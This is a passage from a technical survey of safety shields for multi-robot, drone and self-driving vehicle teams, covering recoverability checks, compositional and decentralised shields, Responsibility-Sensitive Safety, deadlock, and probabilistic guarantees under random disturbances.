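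Some hazards, unlike collisions, mainly affect one of the two agents. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, blows a jet of air downwards that can destabilise another drone below it. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025), in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, measured this effect by mounting two small quadrotors on force sensors. At the closest spacing, with one 13 centimetres above the other, the lower drone's thrust fell to 65 percent of what it needs to hover, while the upper drone kept 90 percent. Force fluctuations were about a hundred times smaller for the upper drone. The lower drone's thrust was nearly normal at a vertical gap of about 60 centimetres.

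If a drone's thrust suddenly drops to 65 percent of what it needs to hover, the drone starts to accelerate downward at about 3.4 m/s² unless its controller responds. A designer might reasonably declare a drone unsafe whenever another drone is in the column of air just above it, but not when the other drone is below it.

Suppose drone A is hovering, which counts as being at rest, and drone B is flying towards the space just above it. Even if B brakes now, it will pass over A and stop on the far side. The table shows MAMPS's flags as it simulates this.

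| Simulated step | Drone B | A safe | A recovered | B safe | B recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaching | true | true | true | false |
| 5 | directly above A | false | true | true | false |
| 12 | at rest beyond A | false | true | true | true |

A is at rest and safe at step 0, so its recovered flag becomes true and stays true. B is never unsafe and recovers at step 12. Both recovered flags are true at the end, so MAMPS accepts the state, even though A was in danger at step 5.

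When the drones actually fly this example, MAMPS keeps accepting states until B is one step away from A's column of air. From there, every assignment leads to a state in which A is already unsafe, so every check fails, including the one for the all-backup assignment, and the loop never ends. The team's terminal set is invariant here, because hovering drones keep hovering, so invariance for the whole team is not enough to make the theorem true.

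In Zhang and colleagues' running example, a robot is in its terminal set only if it is at rest and the whole team is safe at that moment. This rule gives partial protection. If B did lasting damage to A and the joint state recorded it, B could never count as recovered, and the check would fail. The rule does not help with downwash, because by step 12 the air above A is clear and the joint state looks safe again.

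The collision rule in the example excludes the problem because it is symmetric, meaning that when two robots are too close, both are unsafe. Just before the first simulated step at which any pair comes too close, at least one robot in that pair must have been moving. The backup policy never sets a stopped robot moving again, so this robot had not yet come to rest and its recovered flag was still false. The collision turns its safe flag false, so its recovered flag can never turn true, and the check correctly fails. The same reasoning covers fixed obstacles, since only a moving robot can hit one.

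For other hazards, the check should apply the definition of recoverability to the whole team. It should accept a state only if every robot is safe at every simulated step, up to one at which the whole team is in its terminal set. MAMPS could still use the separate flags to decide which robots to switch to their backups. In the two-drone example, however, both recovered flags are true, so they don't identify which drone to switch, and the search ends by switching both. To stop only B, the shield would have to identify the robot that causes a hazard as well as the one endangered by it.

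### The 2019 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS in a simulated square 2 units wide, with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. The robots and obstacles were discs 0.2 units across, and each robot had its own goal. The learned policies came from MADDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a separate policy for each robot using information about the whole team. The reward included a penalty for collisions. Each result is an average over 500 episodes of up to 300 steps.

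Without a shield, the policies performed poorly on safety despite the penalty. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot avoided violations in fewer than half of the episodes. Every robot was safe in every episode under both MAMPS and the shield that treats the team as one robot. Neither gap in the proof could affect these results, because collisions were symmetric and the robots in the terminal set were at rest.

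MAMPS got many more robots to their goals than the one-robot shield did, often about ten times as many. With three robots it came close to the unshielded policies, even though those got credit for reaching a goal after a collision, but with four robots it fell well behind them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent encounters, which send more robots to their backups. The freezing described above may explain part of the one-robot shield's poor results, though they do not report how often it happened.

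The robots' physical limits determined the length of the simulated recovery. Their top speed was 3, their maximum braking was 1, and each step lasted 0.025 units of time. Braking therefore reduced speed by up to 0.025 per step, and stopping from top speed took at least 3/0.025 = 120 steps, which is the chosen horizon. But the printed loop, like Bastani's, counts the state before braking begins, so it simulates only 119 steps of braking and can certify speeds only up to 2.975, a harmless difference.

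Those limits also made the task cramped. Stopping from top speed takes 4.5 units of distance, more than twice the width of the square. Even at a speed of 1, a robot needs half a unit of clear space to stop, a quarter of the square's width, and it shared the square with up to seven other discs. Stronger brakes would probably have let more robots through under the same shield.

### Larger teams

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, judge that MAMPS's centralised shield prevents it from scaling. A central shield must collect every robot's state and send out every command within a single step. But the computation need not prevent scaling, and two papers from October 2026 apply related checks to much larger teams.

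Kim, Zhang and colleagues work with five types of robot that brake and turn differently. Their filter blends each robot's proposed action with its backup action:

action = backup + λ × (proposed − backup)

With λ = 1 the robot takes its proposed action, and with λ = 0 it follows its backup fully. The filter links any two robots that are within 3 metres of touching and gives every robot in a linked cluster the same λ. It lowers λ from 1 until each action is physically possible and each linked pair could still brake safely from the next state. Robots outside the cluster are unaffected. Within it, a robot may have to slow down because of a conflict between two others, much as in the one-robot shield.

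The shared λ ensures that the filter tests the combination of actions the robots carry out. In a variant, each robot chose its own λ and assumed that its neighbours would use the same value. When neighbours chose different values, they carried out an untested pair of actions. Such pairs failed the recovery check in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots, and in 26 of 50 trials with 30. The shared value removed these failures but made the robots brake more. With 30 robots, they followed the backup fully in 8.6 percent of their steps near other robots, compared with 0.7 percent in the variant.

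The main experiment used 50 trials for each team size to compare the filter with the robots' ordinary controller, which already used barrier functions to avoid collisions.

| Robots | Reached goal safely, with filter | Trials with a violation, with filter | Reached goal safely, without filter | Trials with a violation, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 0% | 97.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 0% | 88.4% | 52% |
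| 30 | 85.6% | 0% | 79.5% | 86% |

The result depended on simulating each type of robot correctly. When the filter used one braking model for all five types, 28 percent of the trials with 30 robots had a violation. The guarantee also assumes that two robots can still brake safely when they first come within range of each other. This assumption is easy to satisfy here, since two robots meeting head-on at the top speed of 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² need half a metre between them to stop.

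*GAMBIT* (Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot more than two options. A neural network ranks nine possible accelerations for each robot in the plane, or 27 in three dimensions. The program then assigns actions one robot at a time. It accepts an action only if the robot could carry it out and then brake to a halt without hitting any robot that already has an action, assuming those robots brake too.

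A robot that has not yet been assigned an action still has the stopping path that the program stored for it at the previous step. If another robot's plan would cross that path, the program tries to find the unassigned robot a different action before committing the other robot to its plan. If nothing else works, the robots involved follow their stored paths, as the automated cars described earlier do. Jain and colleagues prove that the assignment always finishes and that the team never collides, provided the program can set each robot's acceleration directly, in any direction.

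The program chose actions for 512 simulated robots in under 100 milliseconds per step, and it also ran with 1,024. Under its control, eight real quadrotors swapped places among obstacles at up to 2.2 m/s without colliding. None of the failures in simulation were collisions. Most were livelocks, in which robots repeated the same movements without getting closer to their goals, often at a gap too narrow to enter while keeping the safety margins.

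## Dividing the shield among agents

Without a central shield, each agent must check whether its next action is safe, even though that depends on what the other agents do at the same time. It can base this check only on its information about the other agents and their commitments.

### A shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, whose central shields could handle only two agents, also tried factored shields, each of which supervises whichever agents are in one region of the map. An agent can cross a border only if the shield for its current region allows it to leave and the shield for the next region allows it to join. Otherwise, the agent takes a default action, which on a grid is to stay put.

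Their example is a corridor of six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. A blue agent in cell 3 chooses to stay there, and an orange agent in cell 4 tries to move left. The first shield blocks the move, so orange stays in cell 4. If a third agent in cell 5 tried to move into cell 4 as orange left, the second shield would have to keep it in cell 5, because the second shield has no information about whether the first will block orange.

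The scheme is safe because each shield permits only combinations of actions that would still be safe if the agents asking to leave had to stay. A refusal on one side of a border therefore never endangers anyone on the other.

Shields covering blocks of 3 × 3 cells prevented all collisions between two agents on four grid maps, and the agents took 4 to 17 percent more steps than under a central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also trained four agents, too many for a central shield, for 20,000 episodes on each of two courses. The agents never collided with factored shields, but without shields they collided 207 times on one course and 14,419 times on the other.

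The extra steps come partly from waiting at borders, where agents crossing in single file have to leave gaps because none may enter a cell until its occupant has left. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that merge when agents come close and split when they separate. Each shield checks only a few steps ahead in a learned model, so it guarantees safety only with high probability. In a crowd, all the shields merge into a single central one. Fixed regions have a similar weakness, and Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling point out that they save little work unless very few agents ever interact.

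### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling instead give each agent a shield that observes only part of the joint state. In their main example, a line of cars follows a leader that the shields do not control. Every second, each following car accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² or holds its speed. It must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without touching it. Its shield observes the two cars' speeds and the gap between them.

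At first, such a shield exists only for the last car. Any other car might be hit from behind, which its own shield cannot prevent. In the model, a collision stops both cars, and a wrecked car can no longer control the gap ahead of it.

The solution is to let each car assume that the one behind will not hit it. The last car needs no such assumption, and its shield ensures that it never hits the second-to-last car. This guarantee makes a shield possible for the second-to-last car, and the same argument applies to each car ahead. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent may rely only on agents earlier in a fixed order, so the reasoning is never circular. The cars do not have to communicate on the road, because the designer decides in advance which cars rely on which.

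Dividing the shield among agents saves a great deal of computation. With two following cars and the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it served all nine following cars in a platoon of ten. However, someone has to find guarantees that make the chain work, which Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call "an art".

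### Promises that depend on each other

Sometimes each agent needs a promise from the other, so no ordering of the agents works. Take the two agents from the previous section, which each choose 0 or 1 and must not both choose 1. Suppose each promises to choose 0 as long as the other does. If both choose 1 at the first step, neither has broken its promise, because the other did not choose 0. Each agent would therefore pass a separate check, even though the pair is unsafe.

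This problem goes away if each agent promises to choose 0 at any step when the other has chosen 0 at every earlier step. There are no steps before the first, so both must choose 0 there. Both must then choose 0 at the second step, and so on. The promises still depend on each other, but each now depends only on the other agent's earlier choices.

Adalat and colleagues build an induction of this kind into the computation of the shield. Their "contract" contains one promise for each agent. A program computes the largest set of joint states in which all the promises hold and every agent can have its own list of permitted actions. Any combination of actions from these lists must lead to a state in the set. The program does this by repeated deletion, much like the grid algorithm described earlier. It accepts the contract if the promises together make the team safe and the starting state is in the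 set. Because it checks all the promises at once, they can safely depend on one another in a circle. Each agent then chooses from its own list without consulting the others.

In one test problem, a runner has to pass through two doors, and each door stays open only while another agent stands on a plate. The runner must always have a way back. If its shield had to allow for the other agents leaving their plates, it would never let the runner through. The shield can let the runner through once the others commit to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

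Separate lists still permit less than a central shield. In the two-agent example, a central shield allows three of the four pairs of choices. With separate lists, only one agent can have both options, and the other must always choose 0. Adalat and colleagues' method selects which agent gets both options during training. They certify a library of contracts in advance, and a program tries them and favours those that have recently produced the most reward. It switches contracts only between runs, because a state that is safe under one contract may not be safe under another.

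This scheme divides the decisions among the agents, but the certification done beforehand still covers the joint states of the whole team, so it gets harder as the team grows. By contrast, the shield for one car in the platoon stays the same however long the platoon is. Each agent must also work out its list from what it can see. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with agents that see only part of the state and cannot communicate. Each local shield tracks every situation consistent with its agent's observations and the safe actions in each.

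### R3R: plans within a fixed radius

Vehicles in the open also meet others that the computation did not include, and their radios have a limited range. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives a rule that keeps such vehicles safe forever, even though each knows only the plans of those within range.

Each vehicle runs its own copy of gatekeeper, so it always has a committed plan that ends in a region where it can stay forever. Each vehicle chooses its own such region, called the backup set. For an aircraft, it might be a circle in which to loiter. The vehicle sends its committed trajectory and backup set to its neighbours, which are all the vehicles within radio range. Let δ be the smallest permitted distance between two vehicles, and R a fixed planning radius. A new plan is valid if it meets four conditions.

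- The vehicle avoids all fixed obstacles and reaches its backup set.
- It stays at least δ from each neighbour's committed trajectory until both vehicles have reached their backup sets.
- Its backup set is at least δ from each neighbour's backup set.
- It never goes further than R from the point where it made the plan, even inside the backup set.

The second condition needs only a finite check, and the third covers all later time. The fourth limits how far each vehicle can stray, so that those out of radio range pose no danger. This requires a radio range of 3R + δ, where R is the planning radius and δ is the collision distance.

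To see where the three comes from, suppose vehicle 1 made its plan some time ago at point A, and vehicle 2 is now making one at point B. Vehicle 1 will stay within R of A, and vehicle 2 within R of B. The vehicles can therefore never come closer than δ if A and B are at least 2R + δ apart, which accounts for two of the three radii.

But whether the vehicles are within radio range depends on where vehicle 1 is now, and it may have moved up to R away from A, which adds the third radius. If the vehicles are now at least 3R + δ apart, then A and B are at least 2R + δ apart, and the plans cannot conflict. If the vehicles are closer than that, they are within radio range, and vehicle 2 can check its plan against vehicle 1's.

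For example, suppose R is 5, δ is 0.5, and both vehicles are on a straight line. Vehicle 1 made its plan at position 0 and has since moved to −5, but the plan will later take it to 5. Vehicle 2 is at 10.4 and is considering a move to 5.4. They are now 15.4 apart but could end up 0.4 apart. A radio range of 2R + δ, which is 10.5, is too short for vehicle 2 to receive vehicle 1's plan, but with a range of 15.5 it receives the plan and has to avoid it.

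### Joining and replanning

Vielmetti and colleagues prove safety by induction over the moments when a vehicle joins or tries to replan. At the start there are no vehicles, so no plans conflict. A vehicle may join only if it has a valid plan.

Suppose no two committed plans conflict and one vehicle tries to replan. If it finds no valid plan, it keeps its old one, and nothing changes. If it finds one, it has already checked that the new plan does not conflict with any neighbour's, and the radius rule ensures that the plan does not conflict with that of any vehicle out of range. The other vehicles do not have to react, so there are still no conflicts. The same argument applies when a vehicle joins.

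Of any two vehicles, the one that plans later must avoid conflicts with the other's committed plan. Each vehicle must follow its committed plan until it has a valid replacement.

The radius rule can require a long radio range. The aircraft described earlier, flying at 50 m/s and banked at 30 degrees, loiters in a circle nearly 900 metres across. Even if it starts circling immediately, it gets that far from its starting point, so R must be at least that large and the radio range at least 2.6 kilometres.

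In the simulations, the vehicles moved at constant speed and could turn but not stop. Their backup was a loiter circle. The largest tests used a city-like area about 100 units wide, with a radio range of 16, a collision distance of 0.5 and a planning radius of 5.16. The turning radius was 0.25, so a loiter circle fitted easily inside the planning radius. Vielmetti and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with up to 128 vehicles, and recorded no safety violations. All vehicles reached their goals in every test except the one with 128 vehicles, where 97 percent did.

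With 32 vehicles, each had an average of 4.7 neighbours when it replanned, and replanning took an average of 1.4 milliseconds. The computation needed to replan depends on how crowded a vehicle's surroundings are, not on the total number of vehicles.

For comparison, Vielmetti and colleagues ran a conventional planner that optimised each vehicle's path over a limited horizon. Even in an empty area, its safety score with 16 vehicles was 37.5 percent at a radio range of 2 and 75 percent at a range of 10, because vehicles often discovered each other too late to stay safe.

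R3R's proof depends on the strong assumptions that neighbours can exchange any amount of information instantly and that no two neighbours replan at the same moment. If two did, both might see that a crossing was free and commit to entering it, each having checked its plan against the other's old one. This is the problem of circular promises again, and the remedy is the same as before, that one plan must come first. Vielmetti and colleagues mention a scheme in which vehicles check again for new messages before they commit, and leave imperfect networks to future work.

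### One action for all neighbours

A robot with several neighbours has to be safe with respect to all of them, but it can carry out only one action. In the three-robot example from the previous section, the middle robot had to brake for an obstacle. The right-hand robot, close behind it, could safely hold its speed if the middle robot did too. Each of these checks is correct, but they assume different actions by the middle robot, and if it brakes while the right-hand robot holds its speed, the two crash.

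The filter for mixed teams by Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoids this by giving each cluster of nearby robots one shared blend of proposed and backup actions, so it tests the same actions the robots will carry out.

The robots can choose the blend without a central program. They have only 20 possible blends, from the full proposal to the full backup. Each robot lists the blends it can physically perform, and each pair lists the blends that keep the pair recoverable. The cluster uses the blend with the largest share of the proposed actions among those on every list. If every pair was recoverable to begin with, the full backup is always on every list, so the robots always have a safe option.

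A pair of robots passes the check only if, throughout the simulated stop, they stay far enough apart and do not approach each other too fast for the remaining gap. Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the speed requirement helps, using runs without the filter. With 30 robots, the distance test alone gave a warning before 67 percent of violations, typically 0.1 seconds ahead. Using both tests gave a warning before 98 percent of violations, typically 0.85 seconds ahead.

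The filter was tested on five wheeled robots, each set up to move like one of the five types, as they crossed a shared central area at up to 0.3 m/s. All five reached their goals without touching when the filter was on, but there was a collision when it was off. This shows that the method can run on real machines, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate how often it would fail. The proof also covers only the instants when the controls update, which were a twentieth of a second apart in the simulations.

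Kim, Zhang and colleagues also simulated a method that did not rely on neighbours cooperating. It treated each neighbour as an obstacle that might move in the worst possible way, up to its top speed. With 30 robots, only 5 percent reached their goals safely, and every trial had a violation. It was probably impossible to avoid every movement the 29 neighbours could make, and in that case the method no longer guarantees safety.

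### Drivers who promise nothing

Human drivers do not send out their plans or run a shield. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. Nothing the car does can ensure that the others won't hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park.

The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore aimed for a weaker guarantee, namely that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It begins with five rules:

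1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. To stop in time, it needs a gap of

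vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

The proof resembles the one for a shield. While the gap is larger than the minimum, the cars are not touching. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum is defined so that the rear car does not hit the front car in that time. If the rear car has stopped and the gap is still too small, it waits. Braking is the backup policy, and the minimum distance is the boundary of the recoverable states.

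Here, however, the proof relies on B, which describes someone else's car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The table shows how the required gap depends on B.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
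| no limit | 54.4 m |

If the rear car assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 7 m/s even though it has followed every rule. If the rear car assumes no limit on braking, it has to treat every car ahead as if it were parked, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable limits, which would define what each driver may assume about the others.

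A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If it also required cars to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a slow vehicle ahead might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there will be no accidents if all road users keep to the rules and assumptions, a situation they call "utopia".

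*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives stronger support for the mathematics by using a theorem prover to check that cars obeying the RSS model do not collide along the direction of the lane. The work also includes software that tests whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes, but the proof cannot establish that real drivers do.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes planners that make a similar compromise. They compute where other road users could go, but leave out any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash. They therefore guarantee that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two.

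### Objections to the assumed driver

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the distance formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they might collide before then. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 12 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car stops in 25 metres and the front car in 24, so the formula requires a gap of 1 metre. But the rear car gains 6.4 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so the cars would collide. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for it and use the larger of the two distances.

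A harder problem is that nobody knows the right values for the formula. Most cars cannot brake at more than about 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. A car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can stop from 20 m/s in about 25 metres. If ice reduces the coefficient to 0.1, the car needs about 200 metres, and on a one-in-ten downhill slope it cannot stop at all. These conditions can also change while the car brakes.

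Few people would want to use a car designed for the worst values everywhere. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own limits and proof. This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but it moves the uncertainty to whether the car judges the road correctly and chooses the right category.

Another limitation is that being blameless does not prevent injury. In the motorway example, a car that follows RSS perfectly can still be crushed by its neighbours. The fifth rule requires it to avoid a crash if it can, whoever is at fault, but sometimes the crash is unavoidable.

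RSS is still in use despite these objections. Mobileye's test fleet was using it by 2019, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

### Everyone safe and nobody moving

If two cars stop nose to nose on a single-track road, neither can move forward, and they will stay there forever unless one reverses. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. Safety proofs do not rule it out, because both cars are safe while they are stuck.

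Deadlock can also involve a longer chain. Suppose four robots arrive at a crossing together, and each waits for the one on its right. Each has a good reason to wait, but as a result none of them moves. A priority order breaks the deadlock by letting one robot go first. In a narrow corridor, this helps only if the robot with lower priority has room to back out.

R3R's induction still holds if every attempt to replan fails from some point on. The vehicles then follow their old plans into their backup sets and stay there. The simulated vehicles could not stop, so a deadlocked one would circle endlessly. Vielmetti and colleagues attribute the failures in the test with 128 vehicles to a deadlock in a crowded area with little free space. They also found that replanning failed more often as density increased. Their rule protects every committed plan and never requires a vehicle to make way, so a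 vehicle loitering in a narrow passage can block the passage indefinitely.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues do not guarantee progress either. In their trials with 30 robots, 85.6 percent reached their goals within the 50-second limit with the filter, compared with 90.2 percent without it, though some of those violated the safety distance. The published figures do not show how many of the late robots were deadlocked rather than merely slow.

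The R3R simulations also made progress easier by removing each vehicle when it reached its goal. A real vehicle would still take up space there, and the others would have to plan around it.

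## Random dynamics and the limits of permanence

So far we have assumed that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. On a real road or in flight, chance also affects the next state, so one simulated run of the backup policy shows only one possible outcome.

Suppose the road to the wall is patchy, so full braking slows the car at anything from 4 to 5 m/s² in each half-second step. If Bastani's shield uses a model with 5 m/s², it lets the car hold 20 m/s for one more step at 52 metres from the wall, because the simulated car then stops 2 metres short. But if the real car brakes at only 4.5 m/s², it needs 44 metres to stop after that step and has only 42, so it hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s.

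Both cases of the induction fail under random dynamics. When the shield accepts an action, the proof assumes that the real next state matches the simulated one. When the shield refuses, the proof relies on the backup retracing a path that was safe in an earlier simulation, but a disturbance can push the system off that path. The terminal set may also fail, because wind can move a hovering drone.

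### Disturbances with a known limit

If the disturbances have a known limit, a worst-case check restores the permanent guarantee. The shield accepts an action only if the backup would then bring the system safely to the terminal set within N steps under every disturbance within that limit. The terminal set must also be invariant under all these disturbances.

The induction now works with "every possible next state" in place of "the next state". If an action is accepted, every state it might lead to has passed the check. If it is refused, the backup moves the system along one of the paths that the earlier check covered, and every possible continuation of that path is safe.

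For the car, the worst case is braking at 4 m/s² throughout. Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 50 metres and ten steps, instead of 40 metres and eight steps. Even on a dry day, the shield lets the car hold its speed only if the gap is more than 60 metres, whereas the original shield required more than 50.

The car's worst case is easy to find because weaker brakes never help. A drone flying between two walls has no such obvious worst case, because gusts could blow it into either one. With just two possible gusts per step, a 20-step recovery has about a million gust sequences. Engineers therefore compute a region that contains every state the system could reach, rather than check each sequence, but for nonlinear systems these regions often grow so large that the check rejects safe actions.

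*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) shows how to build a terminal set that withstands limited disturbances, using a linear feedback controller near an equilibrium. Suppose that in each step this controller multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most α < 1, while the disturbance and the error of the linear approximation together add at most Δ. A state within distance r of the equilibrium then moves to a state within distance αr + Δ, so the ball of radius r is invariant if αr + Δ ≤ r, which means r ≥ Δ/(1 − α).

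The ball must not be too large either, because the approximation gets worse further from the equilibrium. For example, let α be 0.8 and let Δ be c + 0.5r², where c comes from the disturbance. With c = 0.01, any radius from 0.06 to 0.34 works. If c is more than 0.02, no radius works, and this method finds no terminal set at all. (The formula that the paper prints for the radius leaves out the condition r ≥ Δ/(1 − α), though its text states the condition correctly.)

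The construction also closes the gap in the nearest-equilibrium argument described earlier. The backup always uses the controller of an equilibrium whose ball contains the current state, so the next state is in that ball too.

### Disturbances without a limit

Engineers often model gusts and other noise with a normal distribution, which puts no limit on their size. A worst-case check against such noise can never pass, because a gust strong enough to cause a crash is always possible.

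Suppose that at every step, given that the system has been safe so far, it fails with a probability of at least p. The probability that it survives the first step is at most 1 − p. The probability that it survives the first two is the probability of surviving the first, times the probability of surviving the second given that it survived the first, which is at most (1 − p)². After T steps, the probability of survival is at most

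(1 − p)^T

The steps need not be independent, because the risk at each step is at least p whatever happened before. The table shows the highest possible chance of survival.

| Risk per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a machine that takes fifty steps a second has at most a 37 percent chance of lasting 200 seconds. The chance of survival falls towards zero as the run gets longer, however small the risk per step is.

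This conclusion depends on the risk never falling below p. A drone that has landed in a sheltered place may face no risk from gusts. If the risk at step t is p(t), the chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − p(t) over all steps. If no p(t) equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. A machine can therefore have a good chance of staying safe forever, but only if its risk per step shrinks fast enough.

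### Robust shielding and its one-step guarantee

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* requires recovery to be probable rather than certain. It defines a state as "ε robustly recoverable" if the backup, starting there, has a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying safe for N steps and ending in the terminal set.

To test this, the shield simulates the backup many times with random disturbances and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. It accepts the learned policy's action if all the boxes lie in the safe set and the last one also lies in the terminal set. For a system with n state variables, the paper requires K simulated runs, where

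K ≥ (n log(2eK/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²

With probability at least 1 − δ, each box then contains the real state with probability at least 1 − ε. For four state variables and ε = δ = 0.05, K is about 18,000. The proof takes the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a family of shapes is) of boxes to be n, but the correct value is 2n, which raises K to about 34,000.

There are N + 1 boxes, and their errors add up. The theorem states that if the current state is (N + 1)ε robustly recoverable, the next one is too, with probability at least 1 − 2(N + 1)δ. (The printed theorem has 1 − (N + 1)ε where it should have (N + 1)ε.)

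This covers a single step, and repeating it does not give a guarantee for a whole run. Suppose the backup would succeed from the current state with probability 0.95, because one gust in twenty at the next step would make it certain to fail and any other gust would leave it certain to succeed. After the gust, the probability of success is either 0 or 1. The average is still 0.95, but the proof establishes only this average, since it considers the predicted next state before the gust, so the machine may reach a state from which the backup cannot succeed.

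The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not ensure safety over an infinite run, and states that no stronger guarantee is possible under its assumptions because a large disturbance could occur at any step. This is true of unbounded noise, but the noise in the paper's own experiments was always between −0.01 and 0.01, so a worst-case guarantee might have been possible there.

Those experiments used a cart-pole and two kinds of particle that moved among obstacles, with 50 scenarios for each of three random seeds. The robust shield had no violations, while Bastani's original shield was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. On the hardest task, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 percent.

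As the paper says, the tested program took shortcuts that make the theorem inapplicable. It computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. It also used only 1,500 simulated runs. With that many runs, four state variables and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula allows each box to miss the real state up to 15 percent of the time, so the bound guarantees nothing when there are seven or more boxes.

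### A risk budget for the whole run

Bastani and colleagues do without the boxes. Their shield simulates the learned policy's action followed by the backup K times, with random disturbances, and accepts the action only if every simulated run reaches the terminal set safely. If the true probability of failure were ε or more, all K runs would succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)^K. The shield uses the smallest K that makes this at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, K is 59, however many state variables there are. (The paper gives both values as 0.95, but its K of 59 fits only 0.05.)

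The paper compares the time per action for the two methods on the cart-pole, using estimates for the robust shield.

| ε and δ | Robust shield | Statistical shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.88 s | 0.15 s |
| 0.05 | 56.92 s | 0.39 s |
| 0.01 | 1,958 s | 3.03 s |

Even 0.15 seconds is a long time when a pole is falling, though a computer could run the simulations in parallel.

With a constant ε, this is another one-step guarantee. To cover the whole run, the shield lowers the permitted risk as time passes. At step t, counting from zero, it uses

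ε(t) = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

and reduces δ in the same way. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so all the permitted risks together add up to exactly ε.

By the theorem, the shielded policy is ε-safe with probability at least 1 − δ over the shield's random samples. A policy is ε-safe if, from every permitted start, it stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε over the disturbances. The theorem assumes that the system starts in the terminal set, that the disturbances are bounded, and that the dynamics and their derivatives do not change too abruptly. The disturbances must be bounded because the terminal set must hold the system with certainty.

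The proof avoids the averaging problem by adding up the risk of each accepted action. When the shield accepts an action at step t, the action followed by the backup fails with probability at most ε(t), unless the shield's samples were misleading. If the shield then refuses some actions, the backup completes a recovery whose risk the proof has already counted. The backup adds no risk once the system is in the terminal set. The total probability of failure is therefore at most ε + δ, where δ accounts for misleading samples.

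This combined bound of ε + δ is slightly weaker than the published theorem, which bounds the two risks separately, but is just as useful in practice. The published proof treats the samples as if they could be judged before the disturbances occur, but the disturbances determine which states the shield has to check.

### What the shrinking budget demands

As the permitted risk falls, the shield needs more simulated runs to verify it. The table shows this for ε = δ = 0.05.

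| Step | Permitted risk | Simulated runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 33 | 114 |
| 10th | 1 in 3,290 | about 27,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 329,000 | about 4.2 million |
| 1,000th | 1 in 33 million | about 570 million |

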